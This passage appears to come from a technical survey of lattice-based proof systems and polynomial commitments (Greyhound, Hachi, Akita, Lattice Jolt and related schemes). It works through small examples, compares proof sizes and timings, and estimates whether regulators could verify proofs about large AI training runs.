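The proof size hardly changes as the batch grows, but proving and verification times increase in proportion to it. Verifying takes almost half as long as proving. Nevado and colleagues profiled a verification that took 1.25 seconds and found that about 90% of the time went into deriving the reduced statement. Nearly a third of that derivation time was spent combining the rows of the projection matrix. They tried to spread the work over several cores, without success. The Fiat–Shamir challenges have to be computed one after another, and running the matrix operations in parallel made them slower, probably because memory was already the bottleneck.

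Linear-time verification may be tolerable for signatures, where it takes a few seconds, but it is almost unusable for a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Even at one modular multiplication per training operation, the regulator would need about as much arithmetic to check the proof as the developer needed to train the model. Splitting the run into many smaller proofs would not help, because the verification times add up. A regulator with that much hardware could repeat the run if the developer handed over the data. The proof would let the developer keep the data private, but only with the extra layer that hides the witness.

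*Greyhound*, which LaBRADOR's co-designer Seiler wrote with Nguyen, names the verifier's linear running time as LaBRADOR's drawback and uses LaBRADOR only on a much smaller statement left over from another protocol. *Orthus* (Bolboceanu, Bootle, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) says that slow verification appears to be the main obstacle to the adoption of succinct lattice proofs. Its own verification time grows with the square root of the witness size, and for 2^17 Falcon signatures it verifies nine times faster than LaBRADOR. In *RoKoko* (Klooss, Lai and colleagues, 2026), verification time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the witness size, but the proofs take up roughly 200 KB.

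## Greyhound: a polynomial commitment with a sublinear verifier

Greyhound (Nguyen and Seiler, CRYPTO 2024) avoids most of LaBRADOR's verification work by giving LaBRADOR a much smaller statement to prove. As a polynomial commitment, it proves only that a committed polynomial f has the value y at the point x. For a polynomial with N coefficients, a short protocol reduces this claim to a linear system whose number of unknowns grows with √N. LaBRADOR then proves that the prover knows a short solution to the system. The verifier's running time also grows with √N, and the proof is 53 KB for a polynomial with about a billion coefficients.

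Greyhound handles polynomials in one variable with coefficients in Z_q, the integers modulo a prime q close to 2^32.

### Evaluation as a matrix product

We can write the coefficients of f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ column by column into a matrix F with columns (1, 2) and (3, 4). To find f(2), we first evaluate each column as a small polynomial at 2, which gives 1 + 2·2 = 5 and 3 + 4·2 = 11. The second column holds the coefficients of x² and x³, so we multiply its result by 2² = 4. Adding the two results gives f(2) = 5 + 4·11 = 49.

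For a matrix with m rows and r columns, where N = m·r, the same calculation is

f(x) = aᵀ·F·b, with a = (1, x, x², …, x^(m−1)) and b = (1, x^m, x^(2m), …, x^((r−1)m)).

Computing w = aᵀF takes about N multiplications and gives r numbers, one for each column of F. Multiplying w by b takes r more multiplications. The prover can therefore do the first step and leave the second to the verifier. If m and r are both near √N, a, b and w each have about √N entries.

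The idea is older than Greyhound. zkSecurity lists several proof systems that use it, including the hash-based Ligero and Brakedown, and Nguyen traces the lattice version to a 2018 paper. In all of these systems, the verifier never sees F, so it needs some way to check that the prover computed w correctly.

### Checking the long step

The prover commits to F before anyone chooses x, using two layers as in LaBRADOR. It splits each column of F into digits, which gives short vectors s₁, …, s_r, and computes the inner commitments tᵢ = A·sᵢ. It publishes only the outer commitment u = B·t̂, where t̂ holds the digits of all the inner commitments. The outer commitment is about 2 KB, however long the polynomial is.

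Once the prover and verifier have agreed on a point x, they exchange three messages:

1. The prover computes w, splits it into digits ŵ, and sends a commitment v = D·ŵ, where D is a third public random matrix.
2. The verifier sends r short random polynomials c₁, …, c_r as challenges.
3. The prover answers with z = c₁s₁ + … + c_r s_r, together with ŵ and t̂.

The vector z is a random mixture of the columns, and evaluating the mixture must give the same result as mixing the columns' evaluations. In the small example, without digits, let the challenges be 2 and 1. Then z = 2·(1, 2) + (3, 4) = (5, 8), and aᵀz = 5 + 2·8 = 21. Mixing the entries of w = (5, 11) also gives 2·5 + 11 = 21. To claim that f(2) = 45, the prover could commit to w = (5, 10), because 5 + 4·10 = 45. Mixing these entries gives 2·5 + 10 = 20 instead of 21, so the check fails.

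The prover cannot adjust w to suit the challenges, since v fixed it beforehand. It cannot choose a convenient z either, because A·z has to equal the same mixture of the inner commitments, which u fixed at the start. Altogether the verifier has five things to check:

| What the verifier checks | Equation |
| --- | --- |
| ŵ matches its commitment | D·ŵ = v |
| The inner commitments match the published one | B·t̂ = u |
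| w gives the claimed value | w·b = y |
| z and w agree | c₁w₁ + … + c_r w_r = aᵀz |
| z and the inner commitments agree | c₁t₁ + … + c_r t_r = A·z |

Every line is a linear equation in the unknowns ŵ, t̂ and z. (When the coefficients are split into digits, the vector a also contains the powers of the base that recombine them.) The verifier must also check that the three vectors are short.

For a billion coefficients, the third message would be roughly 17 MB, most of it in z and the inner commitments, so the prover doesn't send it. Instead, it uses LaBRADOR to prove that it knows short vectors ŵ, t̂ and z that satisfy the equations. This is an easy case for LaBRADOR, whose principal relation also allows dot products between secret vectors. The prover only has to split z into two digits and cut all the vectors into pieces of equal length.

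### What the extractor recovers

The security proof has to show that a successful prover knows a polynomial with the claimed value. The extractor collects r + 1 accepted answers to the same first message: a reference answer and, for each position i, an answer whose challenge vector differs from the reference's only in that position. As in LaBRADOR, subtracting the answer for position i from the reference and dividing by the difference of the challenges gives a vector s* with A·s* = tᵢ. The same steps applied to the fourth equation give aᵀs* = wᵢ, so the recovered columns produce the w that the prover committed to.

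Again, s* may not be short, and the extractor obtains only a weak opening. This matters less here than in a proof about bits, because any integer modulo q is a valid coefficient. Recombining the entries of s* as digits gives one column of coefficients, whatever those entries are. The prover is bound to that column as long as Module-SIS is hard for the larger norm that weak openings allow.

Nguyen and Seiler prove that this part of the protocol adds at most r/|C| to the knowledge error, where |C| is the number of possible challenge polynomials. Each challenge has 32 coefficients equal to ±1, eight equal to ±2 and 24 equal to 0, so |C| is about 2^124. For N = 2^30 they use r = 1,329 columns, which gives a bound of about 2^-114. This is somewhat short of the usual 128-bit target, and LaBRADOR adds its own error.

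### Packing numbers into the ring

So far the coefficients have been ordinary numbers, while the commitments work with polynomials of 64 coefficients. Storing one number in each ring element would waste 63 of the 64 places. The prover instead packs 64 consecutive coefficients of f into each element:

f₀ = 1st to 64th coefficient, f₁ = 65th to 128th coefficient, and so on.

To evaluate f, both sides also pack the powers of x into a ring element p = 1 + xX + x²X² + … + x^63·X^63. They then replace X by 1/X in p, as LaBRADOR does for dot products, and call the result p̄. The constant coefficient of p̄·f₀ is the value of the first 64 terms of f. The later blocks need additional factors of x^64, x^128 and so on, which are ordinary numbers. So f(x) is the constant coefficient of

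Y = p̄·(f₀ + f₁·x^64 + f₂·x^128 + …).

The small example works in a ring with d = 2, where X² = −1. The packed coefficients are 1 + 2X and 3 + 4X, and for x = 2 the additional factor is 2² = 4. The bracket is therefore 13 + 18X. The powers of x give p = 1 + 2X, and since 1/X = −X in this ring, p̄ = 1 − 2X. The product is

(1 − 2X)(13 + 18X) = 49 − 8X,

with f(2) = 49 as its constant coefficient.

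The bracket is the evaluation at x^64 of a polynomial with only N/64 coefficients, each a ring element, and the matrix method applies to it unchanged. The prover sends Y, the verifier checks that the constant coefficient of Y is the claimed value, and the protocol proves that the bracket equals Y/p̄. The translation adds one ring element, or 0.25 KB, to the proof.

### Why the verifier needs about √N steps

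For N = 2^30, packing leaves 2^24 ring elements, which would fill a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The vector w would then have 4,096 entries, as would z before it is split into digits, and there would be 4,096 inner commitments of 18 ring elements each. Making the polynomial four times longer only doubles each side of the matrix, the lengths of w and z, and the number of inner commitments. The number of equations over the ring stays at around 35, because it depends on the heights of A, B and D and not on N.

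LaBRADOR's verification time is linear in the size of the statement, so checking a fixed number of equations in about √N unknowns takes about √N steps. Preparing the statement takes no longer, since the verifier only has to compute the powers of x in a and b, draw r challenges and expand the public matrices from a seed.

The prover still has to process every coefficient, so its running time grows in proportion to N. Running LaBRADOR adds little time, because its slowest step, computing the garbage polynomials, grows only as about N^(2/3).

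In practice, a tall matrix gives a smaller final system than a square one. Before decomposition into digits, each additional column adds 19 ring elements to the system, 18 for its inner commitment and one for its entry in w. Each additional row adds only two, the halves of its entry in z. Nguyen and Seiler therefore make the matrix 9.5 times as tall as it is wide. For N = 2^30, it has 12,625 rows and 1,329 columns, and the system has about 328,000 unknown ring elements, compared with 455,000 for the square.

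These unknowns contain about 21 million small numbers. LaBRADOR's projection test multiplies each of them by 256 random signs, so the verifier has to process 5.4 billion signs. That is a lot of work for a sublinear verifier, but it would have to process 2.2 trillion if the prover ran the same test on the digits of all the original coefficients.

### Sizes and timings

Nguyen and Seiler wrote their implementation in C, for processors with the AVX-512 vector instructions, and ran it on a single core. Their parameters and proof sizes are:

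| Coefficients | Matrix (rows × columns) | Digits per coefficient | Greyhound's own messages | Whole proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^26 | 3,156 × 333 | 5 | 3.75 KB | 46 KB |
| 2^28 | 6,312 × 665 | 6 | 3.75 KB | 53 KB |
| 2^30 | 12,625 × 1,329 | 8 | 4.25 KB | 53 KB |

LaBRADOR accounts for over 90% of each proof. In theory the proof size grows with log log N, which is almost constant, so the rise from 46 to 53 KB comes more from how the program picks parameters. It optimises each round of LaBRADOR separately instead of all rounds together, and it uses only powers of two as digit bases. Nguyen and Seiler believe they could shrink the proofs without slowing anything down, since the last rounds determine the size and take almost no time.

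For N = 2^30, committing took 132 seconds, proving 41.2 seconds and verifying 2.80 seconds. The prover commits only once, even if it later proves evaluations at many points. Nguyen and Seiler expect that a different set of vector instructions could make the multiplications in a commitment 16 times faster. The security proof needs short challenge differences to be invertible, and the moduli that guarantee this rule out the fastest multiplication algorithm in this ring, so the program multiplies modulo several small primes and combines the results.

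Suppose the developer of a large training run had to commit to one number for each of the 10^25 operations at the EU's threshold. A rough extrapolation from the measured speed puts verification at about eight and a half years on one core, or about three days on a thousand cores if the work could be split evenly among them. A regulator could manage this, because Greyhound's verification time grows only with the square root of the number of committed numbers. Committing, however, would take the developer nearly 40 billion core-years, which is impossible, so a practical proof would have to commit to far fewer numbers.

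### Greyhound and hash-based commitments

Nguyen and Seiler compare Greyhound with the hash-based commitments Brakedown, Ligero and FRI, which underlies most STARKs. They report that Greyhound's proofs are about three orders of magnitude smaller than those of Brakedown and Ligero, and more than 10,000 times smaller than those of SLAP, an earlier lattice scheme.

The figures for the hash-based systems in *Greyhound* come from *Brakedown* (Golovnev, Lee, Setty and colleagues, 2021), which tested all three on one core of a cloud server.

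Brakedown and Ligero have large proofs because they use the matrix method without anything like LaBRADOR to compress the result. The prover sends a random combination of the matrix's rows in full, and the verifier compares it with a sample of columns. For 128 bits of security, Golovnev and colleagues opened 6,593 columns in Brakedown and 189 in the version of Ligero with the smallest proofs. A wider matrix makes the columns shorter but the row longer. For 2^30 coefficients at 255 bits per entry, the smallest possible total for the row and columns is about 29 MB with 189 columns and about 170 MB with 6,593.

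FRI comes much closer to Greyhound's proof size. For about a million coefficients, Nguyen gives proof sizes of 388 KB for FRI, 1,004 KB for Ligero and 9.7 MB for Brakedown. Golovnev and colleagues found that FRI's proofs are at most about ten times smaller than Ligero's, which implies at least half a megabyte for 2^25 coefficients. Greyhound's proof for 2^26 coefficients is 46 KB, around a tenth of that.

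FRI also verifies much faster, in 0.041 seconds. By the square-root rule, Greyhound would need about half a second for 2^25 coefficients, twelve times as long. The gap should widen for longer polynomials, because FRI's verification time grows only with a power of log N. But FRI's prover was two to nine times slower than Brakedown's in these tests, and it ran out of memory above 2^25 coefficients on a machine with 128 GB. There is no FRI measurement to compare with Greyhound's result for 2^30.

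Several other mismatches make the comparison unreliable, and they do not all favour the same side:

- Golovnev and colleagues used 255-bit numbers, so each of their coefficients held about eight times as much data as one of Greyhound's. They found that their own provers ran faster with smaller numbers at the same security level, and smaller entries would also make the opened columns shorter.
- The hash-based figures that Nguyen and Seiler list for 2^26, 2^28 and 2^30 coefficients are really for 2^25, 2^27 and 2^29, which flatters the hash-based systems.
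- The sizes for Ligero come from a version with small proofs and a slow prover, while the timings come from another version with larger proofs and a faster prover. No single version achieved both.

The timings are also from 2021, and hash-based provers have improved since then. The tables support the claim that Greyhound's proofs were far smaller than those of hash-based systems at that time, but they are weak evidence about which kind of prover is faster.

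### Using Greyhound inside a proof system

A proof about training would involve many committed polynomials, for the weights, the data and the intermediate values. If the verifier needs the values of several polynomials at the same point, the prover can mix all their columns into a single vector z. Additional polynomials make the system wider but don't add another z. Each new point requires its own z, so evaluating at many different points adds a lot of work.

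The basic scheme does not keep the polynomial secret. Y reveals more than the value the verifier asked for. In the small example, the coefficient −8 is a second fact about f. To hide such facts, the prover commits to four random ring elements whose constant coefficient is zero, then sends each of them plus a multiple of Y that the verifier chooses. The constant coefficients still show whether f(x) is right, and the random elements hide everything else. Nguyen and Seiler calculate that this adds 0.75 KB. The outer commitments also need short random vectors to hide their contents. This relies on the assumption that a random matrix times such a vector looks random, which is a form of Module-LWE, the assumption behind much lattice-based encryption. LaBRADOR has to run in its zero-knowledge version too. A developer who wants to keep its weights private would need all of these additions, and the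 53 KB proof includes none of them.

The small modulus is a more serious obstacle. Two different polynomials with 2^30 coefficients can agree at almost 2^30 points, which is a quarter of Z_q. A proof system that compared them at one random point could therefore accept a false claim a quarter of the time, even if Greyhound proved both values correctly. Reducing this error probability to 2^-128 would take 64 random points, each with its own z.

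Sum-check has the same limit. With 40 rounds of polynomials of degree 3, its error bound modulo a 32-bit prime is only about 2^-25. Designers usually solve this by drawing the random points from an extension field, whose elements each consist of several numbers modulo q. Greyhound as published evaluates polynomials only at points in Z_q. As Ban and Lee point out in *A Brief Survey of Two Recent Polynomial Commitment Schemes from Lattices*, it is also designed for polynomials in one variable, whereas the last step of sum-check requires evaluating a multilinear polynomial. *Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) addresses both problems and also reduces the verification time.

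## Hachi and other multilinear commitments since 2025

Hachi, by Nguyen and colleagues, extends Greyhound's approach to cover multilinear polynomials and points in an extension field. Both schemes rely on Module-SIS and have proofs of roughly 55 KB, but Hachi's verifier is 12.5 times faster.

### Why provers want multilinear polynomials and small fields

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network goes into matrix products. To check that C = A·B, the verifier picks a random point r for the rows and a random point c for the columns, and the prover uses sum-check to show that

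C̃(r, c) = Σⱼ Ã(r, j)·B̃(j, c),

where Ã, B̃ and C̃ are the multilinear polynomials that encode the three matrices. According to *Sable* (2026), which describes a proof system for language-model inference, the prover's work here grows only with the number of entries in A and B. Two square matrices with 4,096 rows have about 34 million entries between them, whereas multiplying them takes 69 billion multiplications. Sum-check leaves the verifier with one claim about Ã and one about B̃, each at a random point, and a multilinear commitment has to settle both.

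An extension field lets the prover do most of its work with small numbers while keeping lucky challenges unlikely. With q near 2^32 and four numbers per element, the field has about 2^128 elements. The training data and weights can stay as single 32-bit numbers, and only values that depend on the challenges need all four. The speedup can be large. a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports in *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* that shrinking the numbers in its own proof system from 256 to 128 bits made each multiplication several times faster.

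Multilinear polynomials also make random checks more reliable over a field of the same size. In a field of 2^128 elements, two different polynomials in one variable with 2^30 coefficients agree at a random point with probability up to 2^-98. For two different multilinear polynomials in 30 variables, which also have 2^30 coefficients, the probability is at most 30/2^128, or about 2^-123.

### Why the lattice ring fits badly

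Greyhound's matrix method adapts easily to multilinear polynomials. Take the table with the rows (3, 2) and (4, 7), which the polynomial f(x, y) = 3 + x − y + 4xy encodes. Its value at any point is

f(x, y) = (1 − x, x) · F · (1 − y, y)ᵀ,

where F is the table written as a matrix. At (10, 3), the left vector is (−9, 10), and multiplying it by F gives (13, 52). Multiplying that by (−2, 3) gives 130, which is f(10, 3). Only the two outer vectors differ from Greyhound's.

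The larger field is harder to accommodate, because the ring Z_q[X]/(X^d + 1) is not a field. Suppose q = 101 and d = 4, so that X⁴ = −1. Then

(X² − 10)(X² + 10) = X⁴ − 100 = −101 = 0,

although neither factor is zero. Sum-check relies on the fact that two different straight lines meet in at most one point. In this ring, the line (X² − 10)·y is zero for 101² different values of y.

Designers can choose a ring in which such accidents are rare enough, but sum-check over the ring is still inefficient. With 30 rounds and three ring elements per round, the messages would total 22.5 KB for d = 64 and q near 2^32, compared with 1.4 KB for elements of a 128-bit field. Both parties would also multiply ring elements in every round. Nguyen and colleagues identify this mismatch between sum-check and ring arithmetic as the obstacle to using sum-check in lattice schemes.

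Storing field elements in the ring can also waste space. A ring element has 64 places, so if it holds only one field element made of four numbers, 60 places stay empty.

### Packing field elements into the ring

Hachi's packing exploits the fact that, for suitable moduli, the ring contains a copy of the extension field. In the toy ring, let u = X − X³. Then

u² = X² − 2X⁴ + X⁶ = X² + 2 − X² = 2.

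No integer squares to 2 modulo 101, so the expressions a + bu form an extension field with 101² elements. Replacing X by 1/X leaves these elements unchanged, which makes them recognisable inside the ring.

A ring element has four coefficients and a field element needs two, so a ring element has room for two field elements. Hachi packs a pair (a₀, a₁) as a₀ + a₁X². For example, the pair (1 + u, 2) becomes 1 + X + 2X² − X³, and (3, u) becomes 3 + X + X³. This packing keeps small coefficients small, as the Ajtai commitment requires.

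To evaluate a polynomial, the prover needs dot products of packed vectors. Julius Zhang (2026), in *Trace Pairing*, derives the rule for them. Replace X by 1/X in the second packed element, multiply, and then add the result to its own image under the same replacement. Here the product is

(1 + X + 2X² − X³)(3 − X − X³) = 3 + 4X + 4X² − 6X³.

Its image is 3 + 6X − 4X² − 4X³, and the two sum to 6 + 10X − 10X³, or 2·(3 + 5u). The dot product of the original pairs is (1 + u)·3 + 2u = 3 + 5u, so the method gives twice the dot product.

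In general, a ring element with d coefficients holds d/k field elements of k numbers each, so the last step adds up d/k images of the product instead of two. This sum is called the trace. In *Fast Field Trace Computation from Tower of Field Extensions* (2026), Zhang timed the calculation for d = 1,024 and k = 4, where one ring element holds 256 field elements. Adding all 256 images took 295 microseconds. A faster method adds the element to one of its images, then adds the result to one of its own images, and so on. Each step doubles the number of images in the sum, so this method needs only eight steps, and it took 9.4 microseconds.

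This packing turns a claim about a multilinear polynomial over the extension field into a claim about a polynomial over the ring, with d/k times fewer coefficients. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the translation also works with existing lattice commitments, so Greyhound could use it without the rest of Hachi. A proof system would then avoid the 64 separate evaluations that a 32-bit field requires for polynomials with 2^30 coefficients.

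### Replacing ring equations with sum-check

Greyhound's protocol ends with a system of linear equations over the ring, and LaBRADOR proves these equations. Hachi uses sum-check to prove such equations over the extension field. It moves from the ring to the field by ring switching, a technique that Nguyen and colleagues adapted from *Sublinear Proofs over Polynomial Rings* (Huang, Mao and Zhang, 2025).

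Consider the equation (1 − 2X)(13 + 18X) = 49 − 8X, which holds in the ring where X² = −1. Simply substituting a number for X would fail, because no ordinary number 10 satisfies 10² = −1. Written without using X² = −1, the product is 13 − 8X − 36X², and it differs from the right-hand side by a multiple of X² + 1:

(1 − 2X)(13 + 18X) = 49 − 8X − 36(X² + 1).

This is an equation between ordinary polynomials, so it must hold for every X. The prover commits to the quotient, −36, and then the verifier picks a random value for X. If the verifier picks 10, both sides equal −3,667. The prover has to commit first because a prover who already knew X could choose a quotient that made a false equation hold at that value.

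Both sides have degree below 2d, so a false equation holds at fewer than 2d points. For d = 1,024 and a field of 2^128 elements, the probability that it holds at a random X is below 2^-117. If the verifier picked X from a 32-bit field, the probability would be about 2^-21.

At X = 10, the equation is a plain sum over the secret numbers 13, 18 and −36, with public weights:

(−19)·13 + (−190)·18 + (−101)·(−36) = −31.

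The prover can put the secret numbers into a table and prove the sum with sum-check. In a real system, the table contains the digits of Greyhound's unknowns and of the quotients. At the end of sum-check, the verifier needs the values of two polynomials at a random point. One polynomial encodes the public weights, so the verifier can compute its value itself. The other encodes the secret table, and its value is another claim about a committed multilinear polynomial. This table is far shorter than the original one, so the prover can apply the same kind of commitment again.

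Sum-check can also prove that the secret numbers are short. The product w(w − 1)(w + 1) is zero in a field only if w is 0, 1 or −1. A single randomly weighted sum can check this for a whole table, as it does for the equations of an R1CS. In the version that *Sable* describes, the random choice of weights for a table with 2^n entries adds an error of at most n divided by the size of the field. Unlike LaBRADOR's projection test, this kind of check has no slack.

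Other lattice systems also use sum-check. In *SALSAA*, Kuriyama, Lai and colleagues (2025) built a framework for such arguments in Rust, using vector instructions to speed up the ring arithmetic.

### Where the faster verification comes from

Nguyen and colleagues attribute Hachi's speed to sum-check and to its verifier not multiplying ring elements. Evaluating a ring element with 64 coefficients at a known point takes 64 field multiplications, while multiplying two such elements directly takes 4,096 multiplications modulo q, although fast algorithms reduce this. Sum-check can also prove shortness without LaBRADOR's large projection matrix.

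In theory, verification is about λ times faster, ignoring logarithmic factors, where λ is the security level in bits. The practical speedup is 12.5 times, much less than the theoretical 128, but it would cut Greyhound's verification time for 2^30 coefficients from 2.80 seconds to about 0.22 seconds.

The verification time still grows with √N, where N is the size of the table. Hachi's public matrices are random, so the verifier must go through them entry by entry to evaluate the polynomial of public weights. For a training run with 10^25 committed numbers, the rough estimate of verification time on one core falls from eight and a half years to about eight months. Faster verification does not reduce the much larger amount of computation the developer needs to commit to the numbers.

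Hachi already has a successor, Akita, with proofs of 65 to 80 KB according to its developer, LayerZero (2026).

### Getting below the square root

In *HyperWolf*, Zhang, Gao and Xiao (2025) arrange the coefficients in a k-dimensional cube instead of a matrix, so the verifier's work grows with k·N^(1/k). For N = 2^30, that is about 65,500 for a matrix, 3,100 for a three-dimensional cube and 60 for a 30-dimensional cube. They claimed security under a standard lattice assumption (Module-SIS, according to Ban and Lee) and, for 2^25 coefficients, proofs about the same size as Greyhound's with much faster verification. However, they withdrew the paper in October 2025 without giving a reason in its Cryptology ePrint Archive entry.

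Ban and Lee's description of HyperWolf points to a serious flaw. The prover cuts a long vector into pieces, multiplies each piece by the same small matrix A and adds up the results:

A·s₁ + A·s₂ + … = A·(s₁ + s₂ + …).

Exchanging two pieces leaves the sum unchanged, so a developer could open one commitment to two different polynomials. If Ban and Lee's description is accurate, the commitment is therefore not binding, although they state that it is binding under Module-SIS. Module-SIS can be hard for A without being hard for a matrix that repeats A.

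Nine days after the withdrawal, three of the same researchers released a reworked scheme, *Serval* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2025). Its new idea is to prove a vector's exact norm, without slack. The squared norm of a vector is its dot product with itself, but modulo q, a long vector can look short. Modulo 97, for instance, the vector (9, 4) appears to have norm zero, because 81 + 16 = 97. Serval rules out this wraparound by also proving that certain values are bits. It writes the bit check as a dot product too, so one recursive protocol can prove the norm, the evaluation and the commitment together in about log N rounds.

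Serval relies on standard SIS- and LWE-type assumptions, and its designers have implemented it. For 2^20 coefficients, its reported proofs are eight times smaller than those of a 2024 scheme by Fenzi, Moghaddas and Nguyen, and 85 times smaller than SLAP's. Both are weak competitors. Greyhound's proofs are more than 10,000 times smaller than SLAP's, so Serval's could still be much larger than Greyhound's, though the two comparisons with SLAP may use different polynomial sizes.

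*Grand Danois* (Kallesoe and Khoshakhlagh, 2026) starts from Hachi and replaces its random public matrices with structured ones. The structure gives the verifier the shortcut that Hachi lacks, so the verifier's work grows with log N instead of √N. Going from 2^30 numbers to the 10^25 of the training example would multiply √N by about 95 million but log N by less than three. *Grand Danois* also brings back random projections, in a structured form, to prove shortness. It proves the norm and the evaluation in one protocol, which requires fewer commitments.

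Kallesoe and Khoshakhlagh estimate proofs of 80 to 90 KB for polynomials of size 2^32 and report no implementation. The estimate holds only if vanishing SIS (vSIS), a newer and more structured variant of SIS, is as hard as they assume.

Jindo, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), is designed for people who make proofs on their own devices and want to keep their data secret, so it masks the polynomial. The overhead of masking grows more slowly than the polynomial, and Jindo works with many fields. Like Greyhound's hiding version, it relies on Module-SIS to bind the prover and Module-LWE to hide the data. Its proof size and verification time grow with the cube root of N, which suits small statements better than training runs.

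In Hwang and colleagues' tests of their implementation, Jindo proved and verified about ten times faster than CELPC, an earlier lattice commitment, and its proofs were about ten times smaller. Jindo also proved about ten times faster than PIP-FRI, with similar verification times and proof sizes. PIP-FRI is a recent commitment based on error-correcting codes that, like Jindo, hides its data. This comparison is more relevant to a developer with secret weights than one between schemes that reveal part of the witness.

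The table lists results from implemented schemes separately from estimates on paper. The relative figures have different baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the schemes.

| Scheme | Assumption | Proof size, implemented | Proof size, estimated | Verifier time | Implementation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hachi | Module-SIS | About 55 KB | – | Grows with √N; 12.5 times faster than Greyhound | Yes |
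| HyperWolf (withdrawn) | Module-SIS | – | Similar to Greyhound at 2^25 | Grows with log N | None reported |
| Serval | SIS and LWE type | 85 times smaller than SLAP at 2^20 | – | About log N rounds; no comparable timing | Yes |
| Grand Danois | vSIS | – | 80–90 KB at 2^32 | Grows with log N | None reported |
| Jindo | Module-SIS, Module-LWE | About a tenth of CELPC's | – | Grows with the cube root of N; about ten times faster than CELPC | Yes |

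## Akita and Lattice Jolt: lattice proofs for ordinary programs

In September 2026, LayerZero released Akita, its successor to Hachi. LayerZero led the work, together with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Southern California and a16z crypto. The same month, a16z crypto released Lattice Jolt, a version of its proof system Jolt that uses Akita instead of Dory, an elliptic-curve commitment.

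Jolt is a zkVM (zero-knowledge virtual machine), which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. A developer writes the program in a language such as Rust and compiles it for RISC-V, a simple processor design, so nobody has to turn it into equations by hand. Despite the name, most zkVMs do not hide the program's inputs without an extra step that takes a lot of computation, as a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* points out. Lattice Jolt does not hide them yet.

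Both firms have a commercial interest in the result. LayerZero's Zero blockchain depends on Jolt, and a16z crypto is an investor whose portfolio companies could benefit from faster proofs, as The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance* notes. The published figures for speed, memory and proof size come from the firms themselves.

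### How Jolt proves a program

Jolt runs the program and records each processor cycle, which is roughly one instruction, in a table called the trace. The prover must then show that each cycle ran the right instruction, that the instruction gave the right result, and that every memory read returned the last value written to that address.

To check each instruction's result, Jolt uses a huge table that lists the correct output for every possible input. For example, the table for the bitwise AND of two 2-bit numbers has 16 entries. The inputs 2 and 3 are 10 and 11 in binary, so their result is at position 1011, or 11 in decimal, and the entry there is 2. The prover represents this lookup as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at position 11 and zeros everywhere else. The dot product of this vector with the table is 2, and sum-check can prove this because a dot product is a sum.

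With two 64-bit inputs, the table would have 2^128 entries, far too many to write down. But the verifier only needs the value of the table's multilinear polynomial at one random point, which it can compute with a short formula. In the 2-bit example, the formula is 2·a₁b₁ + a₀b₀, where a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀ stand for the binary digits of the inputs.

The one-hot vector would be as long as the table, so Jolt cuts the position into pieces and uses a short one-hot vector for each. In the example, 1011 splits into 10 and 11, which give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each entry of the long vector is the product of one entry from each short vector. If the pieces are 8 bits long, a 128-bit position needs 16 vectors, each with 256 entries, only one of which is 1.

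Jolt treats memory similarly. For every write, the prover records the address as one-hot vectors, along with the change in the stored value. If a program stores 3 in an empty register and later replaces it with 8, the changes are 3 and 5, and the register's value is their sum. A small set of R1CS equations, the same in every cycle, connects the instructions, results and memory.

### What changed and what stayed

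According to a16z crypto, Dory was the only part of Jolt that relied on elliptic curves. Sum-check and the lookup method carried over to the new version. Both commitments have a transparent setup. The main differences, as a16z crypto's *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* lists them, are:

| | Jolt with Dory | Jolt with Akita |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptography | Elliptic-curve pairings | Lattices |
| Field | About 256 bits | 128 bits |
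| Commitments to the trace | One for each polynomial | One group for the whole trace |
| Final opening | Random combination of the commitments | Joint opening of the group |
| Zero knowledge | Optional | Not yet |

The last steps of the proof had to change because lattice commitments require short vectors. With Dory, the verifier adds up the separate commitments using random weights, which can be any numbers in the field, and the prover opens only the total. An Ajtai commitment does not allow this because multiplying a short vector by a random 128-bit number makes it long. With Akita, the prover instead commits to all the columns of the trace as one group and opens them together.

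a16z crypto's *Jolt Alpha*, the project's manual, mentions a few details of Akita's construction. Akita has a large public matrix, like the other lattice commitments, and its opening uses ring switching, the technique with which Hachi turns ring equations into field equations. By default, the prover keeps a copy of the matrix in memory, in a form that speeds up multiplication. It can instead convert the matrix row by row as it reads it. This takes longer for large programs but lowers peak memory use, and the proof is the same.

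### Why the field could shrink

The best general attack on an elliptic curve with ordinary computers takes about √N steps for a curve with N points, so 128 bits of security requires about 2^256 points. Dory computes with multiples of these points, so the field for the polynomials must be just as large. Jolt therefore had to use 256-bit numbers throughout the proof, although 128 bits would have been enough to make a lucky challenge unlikely.

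The security of a lattice commitment isn't tied to the size of the field in this way. Designers can make Module-SIS harder by enlarging the public matrix, so they can choose the field to suit the random challenges. With multilinear polynomials, a 128-bit field reduces security by only about five bits for a program of a billion cycles, and a16z crypto states that standard techniques can restore them.

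Smaller numbers make the prover faster. Processors multiply 64 bits at a time, so a 256-bit number takes up four machine words and a 128-bit number takes up two. With the schoolbook method, multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes 16 word multiplications, while multiplying two 128-bit numbers takes only four. The a16z crypto team attributes most of Lattice Jolt's speedup to the switch from 256-bit to 128-bit numbers.

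### Why mostly zero vectors are cheap to commit to

To compute an Ajtai commitment A·s, the prover multiplies each column of A by the matching entry of s and adds up the results. It can skip columns where the entry is 0 and add columns where the entry is 1 without multiplying. With the toy matrix (5, 17, 42, 60) modulo 97, the commitment to the one-hot vector (0, 0, 1, 0) is the third column, 42, so the prover needs no arithmetic.

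The same works in the polynomial ring. A ring element with a single 1 among its coefficients is a power of X, and multiplying by a power of X only shifts the other polynomial's coefficients and changes some signs. With d = 4, for example,

X·(5 + 17X + 42X² + 60X³) = −60 + 5X + 17X² + 42X³.

The prover needs no multiplications for a one-hot vector. With 16 one-hot vectors of 256 entries per cycle, a program of a million cycles produces about 4.1 billion entries, but the prover's work depends on the 16 million that are ones.

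Small values also help because they don't need to be split into digits. A random 128-bit number has 64 digits in base 4, and each digit takes up another column of the matrix.

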